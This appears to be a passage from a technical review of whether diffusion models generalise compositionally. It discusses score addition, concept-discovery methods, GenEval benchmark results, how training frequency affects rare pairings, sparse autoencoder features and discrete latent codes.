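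In the rare case, the absence of one object is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because even an exact combination would show both objects in less than 1% of rooms. Soiffer and colleagues expected both in nearly all rooms. Empty rooms made up 95% of base images, and 95% of each condition's images showed only that condition's object. In each set, the other three classes split the remaining 5% equally, at about 1.7% each. Multiplying the two conditions' frequencies and dividing by the base frequency gives relative weights of 0.95 for each object alone and 0.017 for both together. The warping is still a failure, but the Gaussian experiments are better evidence.

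From these results, Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that, in some settings of this kind, no method applied after training can efficiently generate the combination from a "vanilla" model. A vanilla model is a network trained in the standard way to estimate scores for the observed conditions, without any architecture or training designed for composition. This definition excludes Bradley's patch network. It includes the standard network that could reach seven objects, but that network had trained on scenes with several marked objects and received the new request directly, so the sampler did not have to add separate scores.

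Bradley and colleagues' single-object experiment is a closer test, because it added the scores of ordinary networks and still produced several objects. A network that uses only the pixels near its own object is unaffected by unfamiliar objects elsewhere. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, each score also depends on one coordinate at a time, but the network has to learn this from very few points far from the centre. How far the sampler can go beyond the training data therefore depends on whether the network has learned which inputs to ignore. Sharing one network among the conditions seems to help. In the factorised Gaussian test outside the training region, training a separate network for each condition raised the uncorrected distance from 0.39 to 0.76.

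### Finding a combination from one example

A network's scores may contain usable information about an unseen combination even if adding the scores of known conditions fails to reveal it. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, tested this by giving their method one image of the missing combination, called the query, and having it generate more.

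The method adds noise to the query at several levels and follows the network's unconditional score uphill to a nearby peak of the density. At a peak the score is zero, so by Tweedie's formula the denoiser returns its input unchanged (apart from a rescaling in this version). The peaks therefore look like clean images, which Wang and colleagues treat as prototypes of concepts. The method fits a Gaussian around each prototype and selects three that together match the query well, pixel by pixel. It then multiplies the three Gaussians, giving more weight at each pixel to the prototypes that match best there. The product is also a Gaussian, so its score has an exact formula. The sampler uses this score in place of a trained condition.

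In one test, the network trained on coloured handwritten digits in 120 of 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour. The 40 held-out combinations came from four pairs of digit and background colours that never occurred together in training. A second test used CelebA faces, with 51 combinations of attributes in training and 23 held out. The table compares the generated images with other real images of the same held-out combination. The score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover:

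| Method | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest trained combination | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Scores of the three nearest combinations, added | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Gaussian around the query alone | 0% | 20.2% |
| Product of discovered prototypes | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Same, after fine-tuning on its own samples | 76.3% | 24.7% |

For digits, the prototypes kept the query's digit and both its colours, although those colours never appeared together in training. This is evidence that the learned score extends to new combinations, because if the network had learned only the trained combinations, the uphill steps should have changed one of the colours. The results for faces are much weaker, since the product covered less of the real variety than a Gaussian around the query, and fine-tuning gave only a small advantage.

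A local denoiser could produce the same result for digits without any general rule about colour. The training images contain patches of every digit colour and every background colour, so only the boundary between the two is new. Smoothing may also help, since the method worked for a black background, which was close to the dark training backgrounds, but failed for a white one.

These results don't contradict the conjecture of Soiffer and colleagues, even though Wang and colleagues started from a network trained in the standard way. The query already shows how the attributes fit together, so the method doesn't have to infer this from separate conditions. The method also replaces the conditional scores, which would be unreliable for an unseen combination, with an exact formula. The baseline closest to Liu and colleagues' score addition did badly on both datasets. It added the scores of the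 three nearest trained combinations instead of scores for single attributes, so it doesn't test whether separate scores for "cyan digit" and "red background" would have worked.

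## Recombination in large pretrained models

In the experiments with held-out combinations, the researchers knew exactly what was missing from the training sets. But the training data of large pretrained models are mostly secret, so nobody can be sure that a strange picture is a new combination. For this reason, Sethi and colleagues argue that benchmark scores can't show whether a pretrained model is generalising or retrieving familiar patterns.

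A rough calculation shows how hard it is to know whether a strange pairing appeared in the training data. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) counts nouns in the captions of 31 million images. "Man" appears 1.8 million times, "gramophone" 756 times and "submarine" 332 times. If gramophones and submarines occurred independently, we would expect 0.008 images to contain both, so the pairing would almost certainly be absent. In a set of 3.1 billion images with the same proportions, we would expect 0.8 such images, and we would have to search the set to find out whether it contained any.

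Even a search for the exact pairing may not settle the matter, because related images can supply part of what a new combination needs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Extrapolated Data Generation*, analyse the example of a peacock eating ice cream. They ask when training images without a combination determine what the combination looks like. If "peacock" and "eating ice cream" depended on separate features of the image, the training data would determine the answer, much as factorised conditionals make it safe to add scores. But both depend on the beak, which helps to identify the bird and also touches the ice cream. If b is the shape of the mouth, its distribution in the new combination is proportional to

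p(b | peacock) · p(b | eating ice cream) / p(b)

The training images determine the first two terms. They don't determine the last, which is the frequency of b among all possible images, including those missing from the training set. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can still construct a valid example if some value of b occurs with each condition separately. A photograph of a parrot eating ice cream would be enough. If everyone eating ice cream in the training set had a human mouth, the guarantee would not hold.

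### Attribute binding, counting and position

*FiRe* (2026) describes GenEval, a 2023 benchmark with 550 prompts that cover six skills. These include counting, position and attribute binding, which means giving each object its own attribute, as in "a red cup and a blue book". A program checks each image against its prompt. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that the best model at the time scored 0.61 out of 1.

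The table shows how far scores have risen. The figures for the two oldest models come from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), those for FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image from *UniSpark* (2026), and those for the last two systems from *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026).

| Model | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
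| SDXL | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The first four are diffusion models. Qwen (2025), for example, describes Qwen-Image as a 20-billion-parameter MMDiT, a type of diffusion transformer. The comparison that includes GPT-Image-2 and SenseNova-U1.5 doesn't list architectures, so it is less clear that these two models' scores are evidence about diffusion.

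GenEval no longer distinguishes the best systems reliably. *EPIC* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that the benchmark's program had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them correct. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) lists a GenEval score of 0.75 for a newer version of Qwen-Image, compared with 0.87 for the original, and a drop in its counting score from 0.89 to 0.57. Yet the newer version did slightly better than the original on a different benchmark's measure of how well images match Chinese prompts.

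A harder successor, GenEval2, spreads the systems out more. These are the results in *SenseNova-U1.5*:

| System | Overall | Verbs | Position | Counting | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| SenseNova-U1.5, enhanced prompts | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
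| SenseNova-U1.5 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The original Qwen-Image scores 0.87 on GenEval but only 0.42 here. The April 2026 survey calls counting and precise position the weakest skills of even the best models, but on GenEval2 the leading systems now have the most trouble with verbs, where one thing has to act on another.

Prompt enhancement, in which a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, raised SenseNova-U1.5's position score from 0.77 to 0.90. The image model must already have been able to draw many arrangements that it failed to draw from the original prompts. But the language model may also have done some of the composing by specifying where each object goes. A score with enhanced prompts therefore measures the two models together and is weaker evidence of which rules the denoiser has learned.

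*GenOlympiad* (2026) tests image models at the limits of their ability, with prompts that include counterfactual scenes, exact quantities and spatial reasoning. The best system, Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image), scored 23.9 under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking. Rewriting the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 helped very little with spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, so unclear prompts can't explain every failure.

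### Eight models and a red circle

Sethi and colleagues gave eight pretrained models much simpler requests. The prompts asked for one to ten red circles on a white background, or a circle in one of nine grid cells, or a circle with a diameter between 10% and 90% of the image width, or an arrow pointing in one of eight directions. A size counted as correct within 25% of the request, and a direction within 22.5 degrees. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models:

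| Model | Size | Count | Rotation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ | 26.7% | 32.5% | 13.8% | 11.1% |
| Shuttle 3 | 16.7% | 49.2% | 31.7% | 61.2% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 20.0% | 41.0% | 35.6% | 32.2% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 16.7% | 58.0% | 74.4% | 89.4% |

FLUX.2 klein had the best counting result, at 58%. None of the eight models followed the requested size. When the requested diameter rose by 1% of the image width, the measured diameter rose by at most 0.076% of the image width, which adds up to at most about 6% over the whole range from 10% to 90%. Some size scores look respectable only because a model that always draws the same circle is right for one or two of the six sizes.

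This is probably a failure to connect words with sizes rather than to combine parts. Few captions state a diameter as a percentage of the image width, and the small transformers that Sethi and colleagues trained from scratch drew every training radius correctly when given it as a number. The counting result is a bigger problem for the compositional explanation, because captions often mention numbers of things, and "seven red circles" needs only a familiar object and a familiar number. However, these eight systems are not the strongest current ones, and FLUX.2 klein has only four billion parameters.

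### How often the parts and the pairing occur

In *RADIANCE*, Ni, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a concept compositionally rare if a model has learned each part well but the pairing has near-zero probability in the training data. They describe two typical failures. A request for a butterfly-shaped bowl may produce an ordinary bowl with a butterfly beside it, and a request for a thorny dolphin may produce a spiky creature that no longer looks like a dolphin. *DCR* (2026) describes a similar drift towards familiar scenes in video diffusion models, where "a glowing clay pot" became a molten object or some other glowing container.

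Frequency is a natural explanation, but these examples can't separate how often the pairing appears from how often its parts do. Thorns are rarer than dolphins, and the training captions of most of these models are not public.

*Imbalance in Balance* controlled the frequencies directly. The researchers chose two pairs of concepts that never occurred together in their 31 million images. They fine-tuned a diffusion transformer that had not trained on any of these concepts, using images of each concept separately. For each pair, they wrote 25 captions that combined the two concepts and had a vision-language model check whether both were present and correctly related in the generated images.

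| Pair | Images of the commoner concept | Images of the rarer concept | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano and submarine | 3,000 | 30 | 16% |
| Piano and submarine | 15,000 | 150 | 20% |
| Piano and submarine | 150 | 150 | 56% |
| Volcano and twins | 1,000 | 100 | 28% |
| Volcano and twins | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Volcano and twins | 500 | 500 | 64% |

Using five times as many images of both concepts made no clear difference, but removing 99% of the piano images raised the success rate from 20% to 56%.

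The researchers attribute the improvement to balance, but a simpler explanation is that the model trained on the rarer concept more often. Fine-tuning always lasted 20,000 steps. In both unbalanced piano sets, about one training image in a hundred showed a submarine, so the model trained on submarines no more often with the larger set than with the smaller one. In the balanced set, half the images showed a submarine. With only 25 captions per pair, the difference between 16% and 20% could easily be chance, but the gain from balancing appeared in both pairs.

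So a model can sometimes produce a pairing that was absent from its training set, and its success depends heavily on how often it trained on each part. This favours the compositional explanation over one in which a model can only reproduce pairings from that set. Making the network larger helped less. In a separate test of models with 100 million to a billion parameters, trained on all 31 million images, the ability to combine concepts improved much more slowly above 200 million parameters.

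It doesn't follow that the frequency of the pairing is irrelevant, because the experiment never varied it. To separate the two effects, *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) uses *pointwise mutual information*, calculated from the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of images with captions:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ]

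Here p(a, b) is the probability that a caption contains both words. If two words each appear in 1% of captions and are independent, they will appear together in 0.01%. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. Two pairs can have equally common words but very different PMI, so comparing them isolates the effect of the pairing. That study covers CLIP and large multimodal models, not image generators. The same comparison on a diffusion model with public captions would show how much the model relies on having seen the two words together in training.

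A model may also know more about a rare pairing than its ordinary output suggests. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, argue that training ties objects to their common attributes. To get a hairy octopus, they compute the network's estimate for "a hairy octopus" and for "an octopus", and add a multiple of the difference to ordinary guidance. In terms of scores, the extra term is

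w · (s(x | hairy octopus) − s(x | octopus))

Both prompts mention an octopus, so the difference mostly reflects "hairy". Jiang and colleagues report better images of rare concepts than with earlier methods, without retraining the network. If so, the network's scores already contained usable information about hair on an octopus, and ordinary prompting gave that information too little weight. This resembles the hidden capabilities that Park and colleagues found in small models. But the method also supplies an outline of an ordinary octopus during sampling, which helps the network keep the animal's shape while it adds the hair.

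### Features inside the networks

If large models combine reusable parts, their internal activity should contain something that corresponds to those parts. The usual tool for finding it is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. As *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes, it turns a list of activations x into a new list

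z = ReLU(W x + b)

where W and b are learned and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A second learned matrix reconstructs x from z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, usually with some way of keeping most entries of z at zero. Each entry, or *feature*, then stands for a pattern that is active in only some images. If one feature is active mainly where there are stripes, researchers treat it as a stripe feature.

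The same paper finds the features specific to a concept and switches them off to stop a text-to-image model from generating that concept. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) tracks such features during generation. It also describes earlier work showing that attention layers in Stable Diffusion and SDXL can map the image regions that match particular words. These maps don't show how far a word's influence extends, since removing a word from a prompt in Bradley's test affected different parts of an SDXL image almost equally.

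If a concept disappears when a feature is switched off, that is fairly weak evidence that the feature represents a reusable part, because damaging anything the concept depends on could also remove it. A stricter test is whether the concept appears when the feature is added to an image that would otherwise lack it. *ESSI* (November 2026) argues that researchers should judge features by both tests. It claims to be the first known work on diffusion models to search for a named concept's features and then measure both removal and insertion with those same features, so the evidence that features can move between images is recent.

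Even a stripe feature that worked in every image would be evidence only that the model represents stripes as a part, not that it has a rule for composing parts. A patch-mixing model can also reuse stripes, and a network that had stored every trained pairing separately might still have a feature for red because red objects have similar pixels.

An experimenter could test whether a network has learned rules for combining parts by inserting a part where it doesn't belong. For example, they could take a wheel feature that works well on cars and carts and switch it on in an empty patch of sky. A network that has learned only the parts should draw a wheel in the sky, while one that has also learned what wheels belong to should suppress the wheel or draw some sort of vehicle around it. The experimenter would have to try this at several noise levels, because late in sampling the network can no longer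 add a vehicle.

### Images with a code of parts

Another approach gives the model parts from the beginning. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models*, Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville (2025) represent each image with a code, a sequence of discrete tokens. Their main version uses 512 tokens, each with 256 possible values. The codes come from DINOv2, a network that learned to represent images without labels. For each position, the encoder assigns a probability to every possible token and keeps the most likely one.

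They then trained a diffusion transformer on ImageNet to generate an image from its code. They also trained a second diffusion model, of the masking type used for text, to generate new codes. The second model first generates a code, and the diffusion transformer then turns it into an image.

This division made generation much better. Without labels or guidance, the system reached an FID of 2.00 (lower is better), compared with 3.44 for an earlier two-step method with a continuous code. The same transformer scored 9.62 with class labels in place of codes. A toy experiment suggests why. A small diffusion model fitted data from hundreds of separate Gaussian clusters badly, but fitted it well when given each point's cluster number as an extra input.

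Lavoie and colleagues combine two images by taking some tokens from one image's code and the rest from the other's. Two codes that differ at every position have 2^512, or about 10^154, possible mixtures. Their examples include crosses between a jellyfish and a mushroom and between a tabby cat and a golden retriever. Few if any ImageNet photographs are likely to look like these.

These are selected examples, and they may not need composition rules. The transformer receives the average of the tokens' learned embedding vectors, not the tokens as a sequence. If half the tokens come from each image, this average lies close to the midpoint between the averages for the two images. The network might therefore be interpolating between a jellyfish and a mushroom in well-chosen coordinates, which the smoothing account also allows. Different choices of tokens give different averages, so the mixtures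 can vary.

A clearer test would use tokens with known meanings. If one group of tokens controlled only the texture of an animal's coat, replacing it should change the coat in any image without changing the animal's shape. Tokens with such separate effects would be the kind of parts that the compositional explanation requires. The rules for combining them would then have to come from the model that generates the codes, because it determines which tokens occur together.

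### Text diffusion models

There are few, if any, published tests of compositional generalisation in diffusion language models. Tests for other kinds of language model are well established, and *CompoST* (2025) reviews three. SCAN requires a model to translate simple commands into actions, CFQ uses questions with complex logical forms, and COGS requires a model to give the meaning of sentences with unfamiliar structures.

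Early results were poor. On SCAN, recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, succeeded only when the test commands closely resembled the training commands. Models trained on COGS often failed when a familiar verb appeared in a different construction, such as when "gave the book to Anna" becomes "gave Anna the book". BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in masked words, also did badly on questions like those in CFQ. That training task is close to a masked diffusion model's, so BERT's failure is a reason for caution, but BERT is old and small by current standards.

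The evidence on text diffusion is indirect. The model trained on OpenWebText learned short-range structure before long-range structure, but this doesn't test whether it can generate held-out combinations. Lavoie and colleagues fine-tuned a text diffusion model to write image codes from prompts, and some of the resulting images were outside the image generator's training distribution. This shows that a text diffusion model can write useful new codes, but the text it was originally trained on could have described the same combinations.

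Researchers could run SCAN or COGS on diffusion models without much difficulty. They would need to train a masked diffusion model from scratch, because a large pretrained model may have seen these public tests in training. The model would take the command as input and fill in a fully masked answer. It would also help to vary how many tokens the sampler reveals at once. If the model answered new commands correctly when it revealed one token at a time but not when it revealed several, the errors would come from the sampler drawing tokens independently rather than from the rules the network had learned.
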